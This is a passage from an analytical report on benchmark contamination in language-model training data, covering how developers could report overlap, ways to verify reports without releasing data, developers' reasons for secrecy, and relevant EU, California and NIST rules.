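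The last entry also covers possible errors in the estimate. The estimate is too high if the flagged questions are easier, and may be too low if questions leaked through paraphrases or user conversations. Suppose the model correctly answered 66 of the 75 questions with leaked answers (88%) and 36 of the 45 without (80%). Memorised answers would likely produce this pattern, but with so few questions the difference could easily be due to chance.

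All this information fits on a page. A developer reporting on 20 benchmarks could reuse the entries on the training data and change only the results and the conditions of the run, so most of the extra work would be in the analysis, not the writing.

### One shared rule or the developer's own

There are practical and technical arguments for letting developers choose their method. Zhang and colleagues had more success asking developers for any figures at all than asking all of them for the same figures. The study that compared four matching rules found that the best threshold varied widely between benchmarks, so any single setting will fit some of them poorly. A developer that knows its data may have good reasons to depart from a default, as the K2-Horizon team did.

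A reader who sees 2% contamination for one model and 12% for another needs to know whether the models differ or only the rules for counting a match. A developer who is free to choose the method can also try several rules and publish the most flattering result. The developer may do this without intending to mislead, since there is usually some argument for the stricter definition of a match.

If a shared rule counts matching runs of 13 tokens, a developer can delete only the text that contains such runs and report zero overlap, while paraphrased copies stay in the data. The figure would be correct and comparable across developers, but readers would learn very little from it about which benchmark items the model had seen.

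A sensible compromise is for each developer to run one simple public script with fixed settings and also report results from whatever method it considers best. The extra search would take little compute compared with training the model. Readers could use the script's results to compare models, and the developer's own results to estimate how much contamination inflated the scores. A large gap between the two sets of results would be worth explaining.

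### Totals or individual items

Zhang and colleagues' protocol would have made only benchmark-level totals public. That was probably the most they could get, since nearly all the developers wanted to avoid identifying the flagged items. A list of flagged items reveals something about the training data. If all the questions from one textbook are flagged, for instance, readers may guess that the developer trained on it.

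Totals can show that a benchmark has a problem, but nobody can check that finding from totals alone. Without Meta's list, for example, nobody could tell whether Li and colleagues had flagged the same HellaSwag questions. Readers also can't tell from a total whether the matches are real. Zhang and colleagues examined matches between benchmarks and the Pile and found leaked questions, but also news quotations, legal phrases, lists of numbers written out as words, and the full name of a camera lens. They concluded that a single statistic can hardly capture such different kinds of overlap.

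A developer could publish more than a total without publishing a full list. It could release a row for each item with its overlap score and whether the model answered correctly, but omit the item's identity. Readers could then apply any threshold and recalculate the clean score, but they could not test whether the flagged items were easier, because that requires giving the same items to another model. If the developer also identified the items, readers could run that test. The developer could still keep the matching text private by replacing it with a label for the kind of match, such as "leaked question" or "common phrase".

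For public benchmarks, developers should normally publish the list with identities. It reveals which published questions the model saw, but not where the developer found them, and it is the only one of these options that lets outsiders test the main weakness of the estimate. The version without identities is a reasonable fallback when a developer can explain what the full list would expose. Private benchmarks are a separate case because a developer that receives the items to search for them could also train on them.

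### Forms that accept "unknown"

Angulo and colleagues argue that a form has to allow "unknown" as an answer. People who test another company's model cannot know what is in its training data, and a form that required a definite answer would penalize those who admit this. Writing "unknown" also shows that they considered the question, which leaving it unanswered would not.

A developer could write "unknown" in every field, publish the form and call itself transparent. Angulo and colleagues warn that their form offers "five places to write controlled without evidence", and that a standard that became a ritual would be worse than no standard. Their checking program flags claims without supporting evidence and forms in which every entry is "unknown", but it cannot detect false entries.

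The objection is stronger for developers than for other testers. A developer holds the training data, so "unverifiable" is rarely an honest reason for direct leaks. Either the developer did not search the data, or it did and won't report the result. A form for developers could therefore disallow "unverifiable" for any question they could answer by searching their own data. Developers who gave no answer would then have to choose "not assessed" or "withheld". Both are awkward for a company to print next to a record score, and readers could count how often each developer used them.

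It is unclear whether this would work, because nobody has yet studied how people fill in the form. Reuel and colleagues note that evaluators have rarely adopted documentation that they must complete by hand, so their own site collects information that is already public. Of the results on the site, 96.5% lack at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. Where developers and outside testers had both reported a score for the same model and benchmark, the developers had supplied none of those settings and the outside testers about 17%.

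Automatic collection cannot replace a contamination form, because most of the facts it would need are unpublished. Asking for numbers wherever they exist is a better way to prevent uninformative answers. A developer can write "controlled" without having done anything, but it cannot report that 120 of 1,000 items matched, and list them, without running a search or inventing the results.

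## How a report could be checked without releasing the training data

A developer could invent the figures in a contamination report, but it could also mislead readers with an accurate search of incomplete data. It might leave out a licensed data set, or search the pretraining data and forget the reinforcement-learning data. For the few models with public training data, outsiders can repeat the search. Most developers won't release their training data, so researchers have looked for checks that require less disclosure.

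| Method | What the developer hands over | What the checker learns | What the checker must still trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership index | A compressed file made from the data | Whether a passage is in the file | That the file covers all the training data |
| Search service | Answers to queries | Match counts or short extracts | That the service searches everything and reports correctly |
| On-site audit | Supervised access to the data | Whatever the auditor looks for | That the developer shows the auditor everything |
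| Commitment | A short fingerprint of the data | Whether data shown later is the same | That the model trained on this data and nothing else |
| Proof of training data | Data, code and saved copies of the model | Whether the data fits the saved copies | That nobody slipped in a small amount of extra data |
| Signed training record | A log of every training update | Whether a passage is in the logged data | The program that writes the log, and the updates nobody repeats |
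| Secure hardware | A signed search result | The result, without the data | The chip, and that the data is complete |
| Secret test | Access to the model | Its score on unseen items | Whoever holds the items |

### A membership index

A developer can publish a file that lets anyone test whether a passage is in the training data, without publishing the text. In *Data Portraits*, Marone and Van Durme (2023) proposed that developers release such files as routine documentation, and they built one for the Pile using a Bloom filter, which is a long row of bits.

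To add a passage to a Bloom filter, a program runs it through several hash functions. Each turns the text into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same text. The program treats these numbers as positions in the row and sets the bits there to 1. To test a passage, the program calculates its positions in the same way and checks those bits. If any of them is 0, the passage is not in the filter, so false negatives are impossible. If all are 1, the passage is probably in the filter, but the result could be a false positive because other passages may have set the same bits by chance.

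*Retouched Bloom Filters* gives the usual estimate of how often false positives occur:

false-positive rate ≈ (1 − e^(−kn/m))^k

Here n is the number of passages in the filter, m is the number of bits and k is the number of hash functions. Adding n passages sets bits kn times, after which any given bit is still 0 with probability about e^(−kn/m). A false positive occurs when all k bits checked for a passage that isn't in the filter happen to be 1.

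With 10 bits per passage and seven hash functions, kn/m is 0.7 and e^(−0.7) is about 0.497, so about 50.3% of the bits are 1. The false-positive rate is 0.503 to the seventh power, or about 0.8%.

Even at this rate, a question can easily match by accident, because checking it takes many tests. Marone and Van Durme cut the training text into consecutive blocks of 50 characters and added each block to the filter. A checker doesn't know where the blocks began, so the program has to test every 50-character stretch of the question. A 150-character question has 101 such stretches. At a rate of 0.8%, the chance that at least one matches by accident is about 56%, so a single match is very weak evidence that the question was in the training data.

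A copied question produces matches exactly 50 characters apart, because neighbouring blocks of the training text both match. The chance that two given stretches both match by accident is about 1 in 15,000. A 150-character question has 51 pairs of stretches that start 50 characters apart, so the chance that at least one pair matches by accident is about 0.3%. Fewer than one in a million such questions would have three accidental matches at that spacing. An exact copy of a 150-character question always contains at least two complete blocks, so a checker who requires two matches 50 characters apart would not miss it.

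The filter for the Pile has a lower false-positive rate, about 0.1%, because it uses about 14 bits per block. Marone and Van Durme tested it on newspaper articles published after the Pile was assembled and found only isolated matches, never two in a row. Some of these were real matches. For example, one article and the Pile shared a 50-character string containing the name "National Counterintelligence and Security Center".

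This filter takes up 27 GB, about 3% of the size of the text, and one machine built it in 12 hours. The developers of StarCoder, a programming model with 15.5 billion parameters, made a similar 26 GB filter for their training data and put a tool for querying it online, according to *StarCoder* (2023). Assuming four characters per token, a similar filter for the 10 trillion tokens that Anthropic reports for Claude Opus 5 would take up roughly 1.4 terabytes, which is a large download but fits on an ordinary hard drive.

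A Bloom filter can't show the text around a match. A checker can partly compensate by testing the question and answer together in the benchmark's own format, but will miss answers worded differently. The filter also misses paraphrases, and it can miss copies shorter than 99 characters that cross a boundary between blocks. The CommonsenseQA question "Where do you buy vegetables?" has only 28 characters, so it could never match on its own.

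Publishing the filter reveals something about the data, because anyone who guesses a passage can confirm that it is there. Marone and Van Durme reduce this risk by storing blocks that do not overlap. Someone who has found one block must guess all 50 characters of the next one together, instead of trying one character at a time.

A downloadable filter is particularly useful for private benchmarks because their creators can check the secret items on their own computers, without sending them to the developer.

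Outsiders can also use the model to look for gaps in the filter. If a model reproduces several hundred characters of an obscure text word for word and the filter contains none of it, the developer probably left the source out of the filter. But models reproduce only a small part of their training data, so a developer could leave out a good deal of it without anyone noticing.

### Search services and on-site audits

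Outsiders can also ask the developer to run searches for them. Marone and Van Durme mention that researchers who had extracted memorised text from GPT-2 asked its developers to search the training data for that text. This takes the developer little effort, but the researchers have to trust the answer, and the developer sees every passage they ask about.

A permanent search service lets outsiders search the data without asking each time. StarCoder's developers offered one alongside their filter. A service that displays the text around each match is more informative than a Bloom filter, but users can copy a whole document by searching for a phrase, reading the next few words, searching for those, and repeating. Returning only the number of matches makes copying much harder, but then users can't distinguish a leaked question from a harmless quotation.

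An auditor working on the developer's premises avoids this trade-off. The auditor can try several matching rules, read the matching documents and search for paraphrases, then publish only the results. This would address most criticisms of internal checks. STREAM has a similar provision that lets a developer show dangerous details to an independent body.

An auditor can search only the data the developer provides. Comparing that data with training logs and web crawl records should expose large omissions, but if the logs and records are imprecise, even a cooperative developer couldn't prove that the data was complete.

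### Committing to the data in advance

A developer could also clean up its data after learning an auditor is coming. Publishing a *cryptographic commitment* beforehand rules this out. In the simplest form, the developer combines the data with a random number and publishes a hash of the result. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) gives the two properties a commitment needs: it reveals nothing about the content, and nobody can feasibly produce different content that fits it.

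For a large data set, the developer can use a Merkle tree. The developer hashes every document, then hashes the hashes in pairs, and repeats this until only one hash, the root, remains. Publishing the root commits the developer to every document. To show later that a document was in the set, the developer reveals it and the hashes along its path to the root, about 30 for a set of a billion documents. Proving that a test item is absent is harder, because someone still has to search all the documents.

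An auditor can use the commitment to confirm that the data being searched is the data the developer committed to, but not that the model was trained on it. A developer could commit to a clean data set and train on a contaminated one. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026), which proposes Merkle trees for recording training data, acknowledges that they protect the record from tampering but do not prove that the training was done correctly.

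### Linking the data to the model

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) defines a *proof of training data* as any procedure by which a developer can convince a checker that particular data produced a particular model. In the paper's version, the developer gives the checker the data, the training code and the checkpoints (copies of the model saved at intervals during training). Retraining the whole model would take far too much computation, so the checker uses tests that need less.

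Before training, the developer hashes the data set and uses the hash to set the model's random starting weights and the order of the examples. Changing a single character of the data would produce a completely different order, which makes it very hard to invent a false data set afterwards that fits the checkpoints.

The checker then tests whether the model saw the examples in that order. A model is usually best at predicting a text just after training on it, and the advantage fades later. The checker takes 1% of the examples from each segment of training and tests whether the model predicts them best at the next checkpoint. If a segment looks suspicious, the checker can rerun that part of the training and compare the resulting weights with the developer's.

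These tests add about 1.3% to the computation needed for training, not counting any retraining. Choi and colleagues demonstrated them on a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters and on Pythia models with up to 1 billion.

The method has a serious weakness for detecting contamination because the checker can test the data that the developer declared but does not know what undeclared text to look for. Retraining would reveal extra data only if the checker chose a segment that contained it. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method would miss a modest amount of data added to a few segments. The smallest addition in their main experiment was 5% of a segment, or about 25 million tokens, while the whole of MMLU is only about 1.4 million tokens at 100 tokens per question.

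The method also does not apply to reinforcement learning, because the model generates the data during training, so the developer cannot fix it in advance. It would therefore not have covered the stage in which Olmo 3 was trained on the ZebraLogic puzzles.

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a system that records training as it happens. For each update to the model, the system logs fingerprints of the weights before and after, along with hashes of the data. It then repeats a random 1% of the updates, which the developer cannot predict, to check that the logged data produces the logged change. Each entry is signed and linked to the previous one, so nobody can alter the log later without detection. Outsiders can search the hashes for a passage to find out whether the model trained on it.

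Liu and Sharma tested the system on models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. At the largest size, it made training at most 19% slower and used at most 11% more memory. It reliably detected extra data spread through the training run, which Choi and colleagues' method did not.

The random checks are less likely to catch a small, concentrated addition. If each update uses about half a million tokens, as in Choi and colleagues' GPT-2 experiment, a developer could fit all of MMLU into three updates. The chance that the system would rerun at least one of them is about 3%. A developer that wanted a lasting benefit would probably have to repeat the questions throughout training, since models tend to forget items they saw only briefly. With 300 altered updates, the chance of detection rises to 95%. A developer has no reason to hide an accidental leak, and a search of the log should find any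 exact copies.

The log is only as trustworthy as the program that writes it, which runs on the developer's own computers. Liu and Sharma disguise the program's code to make tampering difficult. They state that they assume the developer cannot forge or modify it, but a well-funded company might be able to.

### Mathematical proofs and secure hardware

A zero-knowledge proof would remove the need to trust such a program. It certifies that a calculation is correct, and anyone can check it without seeing the private data. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) distinguishes proofs about a model's output, about every step of its training, and about some overall property of the training. Proving every step would link the data to the model, but it is very slow. Liu and Sharma cite a system that takes just under a second per update for a model with only 10 million parameters.

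*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) argues that the computation required is not a fundamental barrier and proposes a verification design for the largest models. Liu and Sharma describe the design as a sketch that depends on dedicated hardware.

Less ambitious proofs are more practical but establish less. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) proves that a model achieves a claimed result on chosen text without revealing the model's weights. Such a proof could confirm that a developer calculated a benchmark score correctly, but a model that had memorised the answers would also pass. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) proves that the examples used in fine-tuning came from a committed data set. Fine-tuning is a sensible place to start because developers can do it by changing only a small part of the model.

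Some processors can run a program in a protected area that the computer's owner cannot inspect or alter, then sign a statement of which program ran on which data. Anyone relying on the signature has to trust the hardware. According to *IMMACULATE* (2026), running a program this way is nearly as fast as running it normally, whereas zero-knowledge proofs give stronger guarantees but require much more computation.

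A developer could run a public contamination script in such a protected area and publish the signed result. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a similar system for running a model on private inputs. The system's signature includes a hash of each input, which a checker compares with the owner's published commitment. The same design should work for a contamination search, although searching many terabytes of text is a different task. The signature would show that the script ran correctly on the committed data, but not that the developer had trained the model on that data.

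### Covering every training stage

All of these methods can fail if the developer leaves out a stage of training. Suppose a company keeps a perfect record of its reinforcement learning, but the model it started from had already been trained on the test during fine-tuning. The score would be inflated even though the record was accurate. To prevent this, the final weights recorded for each stage have to match the starting weights of the next, from the first pretraining update to the model that was tested.

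No one has demonstrated a published method on such a complete chain for a leading commercial model. The largest model in Liu and Sharma's experiments had 2 billion parameters, while Llama 3 70B, from 2024, has about 35 times as many. For now, the most practical option is probably for developers to commit to each stage's data as they use it and later let an auditor search it. An auditor could still miss a deliberate fraud, but would have a good chance of finding an overlooked data set or a badly chosen matching rule, which are probably the more common problems.

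### Secret test items

Another approach requires no access to the training data. An independent organisation writes new test items, keeps them secret and runs the test. The developer provides access to the model and learns only the score. If the items have stayed secret, the model cannot have memorised them. It may still have been trained on the documents used to write them, or on very similar problems.

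A much lower score on equally difficult secret items would cast doubt on a model's public benchmark score, but a secret test can't show how contaminated the public benchmark is. The items also become less secret with use. If the organisation tests a model through the developer's online service, the developer receives every question. The organisation must either get an enforceable promise that the developer will not keep the questions or run the model on computers that the developer cannot monitor.

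Readers also have to trust the organisation, as a dispute over FrontierMath showed. FrontierMath is a benchmark of difficult mathematics problems that the research group Epoch AI keeps hidden. Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026) recount in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* that OpenAI announced its score on the benchmark before Epoch AI disclosed that OpenAI had funded it.

This does not show that OpenAI trained on the problems or that its score was wrong. But a company that pays for a test may be able to see the problems or influence which ones the authors include, and readers cannot check a hidden test. Epoch AI later found errors in some of the problems through an internal review, and outsiders could have looked for them too if the benchmark had been public.

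Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, recommend that organisations outside the leading AI companies use government and philanthropic funding to maintain secret test sets under strict access controls. They name several that already do related work, including Epoch AI, CAISI, the UK's AI Security Institute and their own employer, RAND. Public funding would reduce dependence on AI companies, but before publishing a score, any organisation that runs such a test should disclose who paid for it and who has seen the items.

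### Open procedures and protected items

Secrecy makes a test harder to check, but publishing too much can ruin it. If a contamination report reprints the questions and answers, web crawlers may collect the report and add them to the next model's training data. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, describe the problem with a simple model of how a benchmark's validity changes over time:

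validity next period = (1 − rate of loss) × validity now + renewal

In Esposito and Zhang's model, a benchmark loses validity faster as language models improve and as more people see its items. Renewing that validity depends on money, expert question writers and how accountable the benchmark's owners are. Publishing the items therefore lowers validity, while publishing the procedures raises it by making the owners more accountable. Esposito and Zhang assume these effects, so their model clarifies the argument but is not evidence of how large either effect is.

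One proposal is that the organisation running a benchmark should keep the items in current use secret but publish how it writes them, how it tests for contamination, who governs the benchmark and when it retires old items. The organisation should also be independent of the companies it evaluates.

Publishing contamination flags for a public benchmark adds little risk, since the questions are already online. The developer can reduce the risk further by listing item numbers without the questions and answers. For a secret benchmark, the organisation can publish the totals, the matching rule and a cryptographic commitment to the full list of items and flags. When it retires the benchmark, it can release the list so that anyone can check it against the commitment and recalculate the totals. By then, though, the developer may have replaced the model.

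## What keeps developers from publishing, and what rules require

A developer could publish most of a contamination report today without releasing any training data, but few do. Developers' usual reasons for secrecy concern the data itself, and many of those reasons are weaker when a developer publishes only figures.

### Trade secrets

Rival developers can hire similar engineers and buy similar chips, so carefully chosen training data may be one of the few advantages they can't quickly buy. A company may spend years learning which sources help and in what proportions. In its GPT-4 report, OpenAI cited competition and safety as its reasons for not describing how it built its data set.

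EU regulators have accepted much of this argument. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out what developers must publish about their training data under the EU's AI Act. To protect trade secrets, the Commission does not require developers to disclose the exact mix of sources or the details of how they curate them. For data licensed directly from copyright holders, a developer has to state only that it has such licences and what kinds of content they cover, such as text or images.

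Totals for each benchmark would reveal almost none of this. A rival who learns that 12% of a benchmark's items matched still doesn't know which sources the developer used or how much of each. Separate figures for each training stage would reveal more. If half of a mathematics benchmark turned up in the reinforcement-learning data, rivals could guess which skills the developer had been training for. A developer worried about this could publish one combined figure, but readers would then know less about how long the effect of a leak was likely to last.

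### Copyright and privacy

Copyright is a harder problem because anything a developer publishes about its data could help a future plaintiff. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle with authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. The Commission designed its template partly to help copyright holders enforce their rights. Slaughter and May's *How to train your GPAI model*, a law firm's commentary on an early version of the template, describes developers as increasingly reluctant to disclose their data while copyright holders press for more openness.

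The total number of flagged items in each benchmark would give a plaintiff little evidence, but a list of those items might give more. Many benchmarks contain other people's exam questions, news articles or textbook passages. If a developer flags every question from one publisher's exam, the publisher has a good reason to investigate. The developer could avoid identifying such items but still list the flagged items from benchmarks whose authors wrote the questions themselves and released them under an open licence. Secrecy also protects a developer less once a lawsuit has begun, because a court can order the developer to let the other side inspect the data.

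Training data can also include personal information and users' conversations, and publishing the text around each match could expose some of it. Developers could avoid almost all of this risk by publishing only totals and item numbers, which contain no personal text. They would still need to control which employees or auditors can read the matches.

### What a search would cost

A developer can search trillions of training tokens for all its benchmarks at once. The script that Zhang and colleagues wrote loads the n-grams from all the test items into memory and then goes through the training data once. Twenty benchmarks with 10,000 items of 100 tokens each contain fewer than 20 million different 13-token runs. Storing a 16-byte fingerprint of each run would take about 300 megabytes, which fits easily in a laptop's memory.

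Meta's figures for Llama 2 allow a rough estimate of the cost of a contamination check. Its search used about 10,500 core-hours for a training set of 2 trillion tokens, which is about $500 at an assumed price of 5 cents per core-hour. Searching 30 trillion tokens would cost about $8,000 at the same rate. Even ten times that amount would be trivial for a company that trains leading models.

Searching for paraphrases costs much more. The Olmo 3 researchers used about 384 GPU-hours to compute embeddings for 260 gigabytes of text. At four bytes per token, 30 trillion tokens take up about 120 terabytes, so the same method would need roughly 177,000 GPU-hours. At an assumed $3 per GPU-hour, that comes to about $530,000, plus the cost of having a model judge the closest matches. A small developer might reasonably search only a sample. A large one may spend a comparable sum on a single result. *Can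 We Trust AI Benchmarks?* cites an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to get a high score on ARC-AGI.

Staff time may be the larger expense. Someone has to locate the data for every training stage, inspect the matches and repeat the work when the company releases a new model or adds a benchmark. Still, Writer, a much smaller company than OpenAI or Google, checked 27 benchmarks with a script from Zhang and colleagues. Cost is a poor reason to publish no figures, though developers can fairly cite it for limiting searches for paraphrases.

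### The lack of an agreed method

A developer can also argue that publishing a misleading figure is worse than publishing none, because readers may mistake the effect of a broad matching rule for cheating. Publishing the rule and the results for each item would only partly solve this problem, since outsiders still couldn't rerun the search with a different rule.

Zhang and colleagues reply that methods that use the training data, though imperfect, are far less limited than the tests available to outsiders. They also cite the Foundation Model Transparency Index as an earlier case in which public scoring helped improve disclosure.

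An official body could also recommend a default method. One candidate is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) offers guidance to outside evaluators. The network's members include the EU, the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan, and it aims to develop internationally recognised ways of measuring advanced AI.

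### The penalty for candour

Suppose two developers report scores of 80% and 81% on the same benchmark, and contamination has inflated both by 3 points. If the first developer publishes its clean score of 77% and the second doesn't publish its own, the second appears to lead by 4 points instead of 1, and the first may lose customers as a result.

Developers' strongest reason for not publishing contamination figures is that the figures themselves would harm them, even if they kept the data private. This may also explain why so few developers adopted the shared protocol. A developer would lose much less by reporting contamination if its rivals had to report theirs at the same time.

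The penalty does not always stop developers from publishing. Anthropic, for example, still published a CharXiv score after disclosing heavy overlap. Disclosure can also protect a developer, because one that searched convincingly and found little overlap could easily answer accusations like those OpenAI faced over ARC-AGI.

### The case for publishing anyway

Zhang and colleagues' comparison with confidence intervals rests on the principle that anyone who publishes a number should say how far readers can trust it. A developer that found the work too burdensome could avoid it by not advertising the score.

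The comparison is fair as an argument about responsibility, but a confidence interval gives a range for the true score and an overlap figure doesn't. As earlier sections showed, even a high overlap may have little effect on the score. The case for publishing overlap figures is stronger in another respect, because nobody outside the company can calculate them. By contrast, any reader who knows that a model scored 80% on 1,000 questions can calculate a 95% confidence interval of about 2.5 points either way.

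Some developers seem not to publish out of habit. Writer, Alibaba and Apple passed the researchers' survey only after receiving a letter, so secrecy and cost were evidently not decisive for them. But the researchers wrote to every developer that scored 0, and the other 21 still scored 0 afterwards, so polite requests are unlikely to make reporting normal.

Benchmark scores also matter to regulators. According to *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, the EU will rely on benchmarks when it decides which general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", the category with the strictest duties. An inflated score could therefore affect a developer's legal obligations as well as its reputation.

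### The EU's public summary

The AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model on the EU market to publish a summary of its training content, even if the model is open source. Anthropic's summary for Claude Opus 5 is an example. The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce this duty since August 2, 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2027 to publish theirs.

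The European Commission's template covers every stage from pretraining to fine-tuning, but has no field for overlap with test sets. A developer has to name a public data set only if it makes up more than 3% of all the public data of its kind used in training. If a developer used 5 trillion tokens of public text, the threshold would be 150 billion tokens. MMLU has about 1.4 million tokens, so a developer could train on the whole benchmark without having to name it.

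Other fields are slightly more useful. The provider has to give the date it last collected data, which helps evaluators choose questions about later events. It also has to list the largest 10% of the web domains it crawled, by amount of content, and state whether it trained on users' conversations. These answers can show that a leak was possible, but not that one occurred. The template does not cover material that a model looks up while answering, so it gives no information about run-time contamination.

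The AI Office checks whether a provider has completed the summary properly, but it doesn't check whether particular works were in the training data. A false statement that a developer had excluded a benchmark would therefore be hard to catch this way.

### The EU Code of Practice

The AI Act also requires developers to keep technical documentation, and it places further duties on developers of models with systemic risk. Developers can follow the Code of Practice to meet these obligations or show that they comply in some other way (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025).

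The Code's technical documentation includes the European Commission's *Model Documentation Form*, in which developers describe how they obtained, selected and processed their training, testing and validation data, and give the size of each. They do not have to report how much of the test data also appears in the training data. A careful developer might mention decontamination under data processing, but the form's examples of processing are removing advertisements, splitting text into tokens and adding machine-translated variants.

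Most of these answers would not reach the public anyway. Under the European Commission's *Transparency Chapter*, the AI Office and national authorities can obtain the information on request and must keep it confidential. Companies that build products on the model receive some of the information, including the description of data processing. The Code only encourages developers to consider publishing the rest.

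The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* comes closest to a contamination rule. It applies only to developers of models with systemic risk, which the experts who led the drafting assumed would be about 5 to 15 companies. These companies must evaluate systemic risks with "high scientific and technical rigour", which includes internal validity, meaning results free of flaws in the method. The chapter lists ways a developer may demonstrate internal validity, including keeping test data out of training, for example by respecting canary strings.

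This is an example of good practice and does not separately require developers to measure overlap. A developer could instead cite large samples, repeated tests or careful inspection of the model's answers. The rule covers evaluations of serious risks, such as help with cyberattacks, but not the general benchmark scores a company advertises at a launch.

Two other provisions are more concrete. Evaluation teams, including independent ones, must receive relevant training data "as appropriate" for the risk and the method, and they could cite this when asking to search the data. A developer also may not store or analyse the questions and answers from an outside evaluation without the evaluators' express permission. For these evaluations, that would close one route by which test items reach training data.

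Developers send their full results to the AI Office in a Model Report. They publish a summary only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they may remove sensitive commercial information. The AI Office could therefore learn about contamination that readers of the public score never hear about.

The chapter also gives regulators their own reason to ask about contamination. A developer can skip independent evaluation of a risk if its new model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. One condition is that the new model scores no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor differences. Suppose the earlier model scored 80%, but would have scored 75% without leaked answers, and the new model scores 79% without any leaks. The new model would meet this condition although it is more capable. The developer would still have to meet the other conditions, but contamination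 would have made this one less effective as a safeguard.

### California, NIST and OpenAI's playbook

California has two relevant laws, both in force since January 1, 2026. Assembly Bill 2013 requires developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of their training data, including its sources, whether it contains copyrighted or personal information, and when they collected the data. Its definition of training includes testing and validation, so developers might have to describe their test sets as well. But the law doesn't require developers to disclose whether the test sets overlap with the rest of the data.

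Senate Bill 53 requires developers of the models trained with the most computing power to publish a report with each new one. The largest companies must also summarise their catastrophic-risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators were involved. The law does not require overlap figures, though a developer could include them as evidence that its risk tests were sound.

NIST, the US standards agency, issued draft practices for automated benchmark evaluations in January 2026. Its guidance is voluntary, so it cannot require developers to search their training data or publish the results. Many evaluators who might follow it have no access to that data.

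The same difficulty affects OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), which defines contamination broadly, as exposure to tasks, answers or close variants in training or during the test. The playbook recommends that outside evaluators report how they checked for contamination and how any confirmed cases affected the score. It also recommends using private or new tasks where possible and testing whether a model can reproduce details of a task before solving it.

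This is sound advice, and more specific than anything in the EU's template, but it gives the work to people who can't search the training data. OpenAI's list of what it provides to help them includes guidance on getting the best performance from its models and, where needed, records of their reasoning, but not overlap figures. For a public benchmark, OpenAI could run the search itself and give evaluators the flagged items, which would be far more informative than asking the model to recite them.

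OpenAI hopes that the playbook will influence national and international standards. In *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*, the company again lists the checks used to validate results among the things evaluators should disclose. If standards bodies adopt this wording, they could also require the developer to supply any part of the check that only the developer can perform.

| Rule or guidance | Overlap with test sets | Who receives the answers | Binding? |
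|---|---|---|---|
| EU summary of training content | No field for it | The public | Yes |
| EU Model Documentation Form | No field for it | Authorities on request; some parts go to companies using the model | No, but the underlying duties are |
| EU Safety & Security Chapter | Keeping test data out of training is an example of good method | The AI Office; the public may get a summary | No, but the underlying duties are |
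| California Assembly Bill 2013 | Not required | The public | Yes |
| California Senate Bill 53 | Not required | The public | Yes |
| OpenAI's playbook | Evaluators report how they checked for contamination | Readers of the evaluation | No |

### Where a requirement could begin

The EU's template would need only a small change to cover contamination checks. The Commission has said it will review the template as it gains experience, and it could add a question about which benchmarks developers searched for and what they found. Developers can already report this in the voluntary comment boxes at the end of most sections. Overlap figures would serve one of the Commission's stated aims, which is to help researchers evaluate a model's limitations.

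Conferences and leaderboards could act sooner, since they set their own conditions of entry. A leaderboard could show an overlap figure beside each score, or "not reported" where the developer had supplied none. Leaderboards would be wise to accept entries without a figure at first, particularly from outside testers. Every developer would then be asked for the same figure at the same time, and if one company reported 12%, readers would also see which of its rivals had reported nothing.
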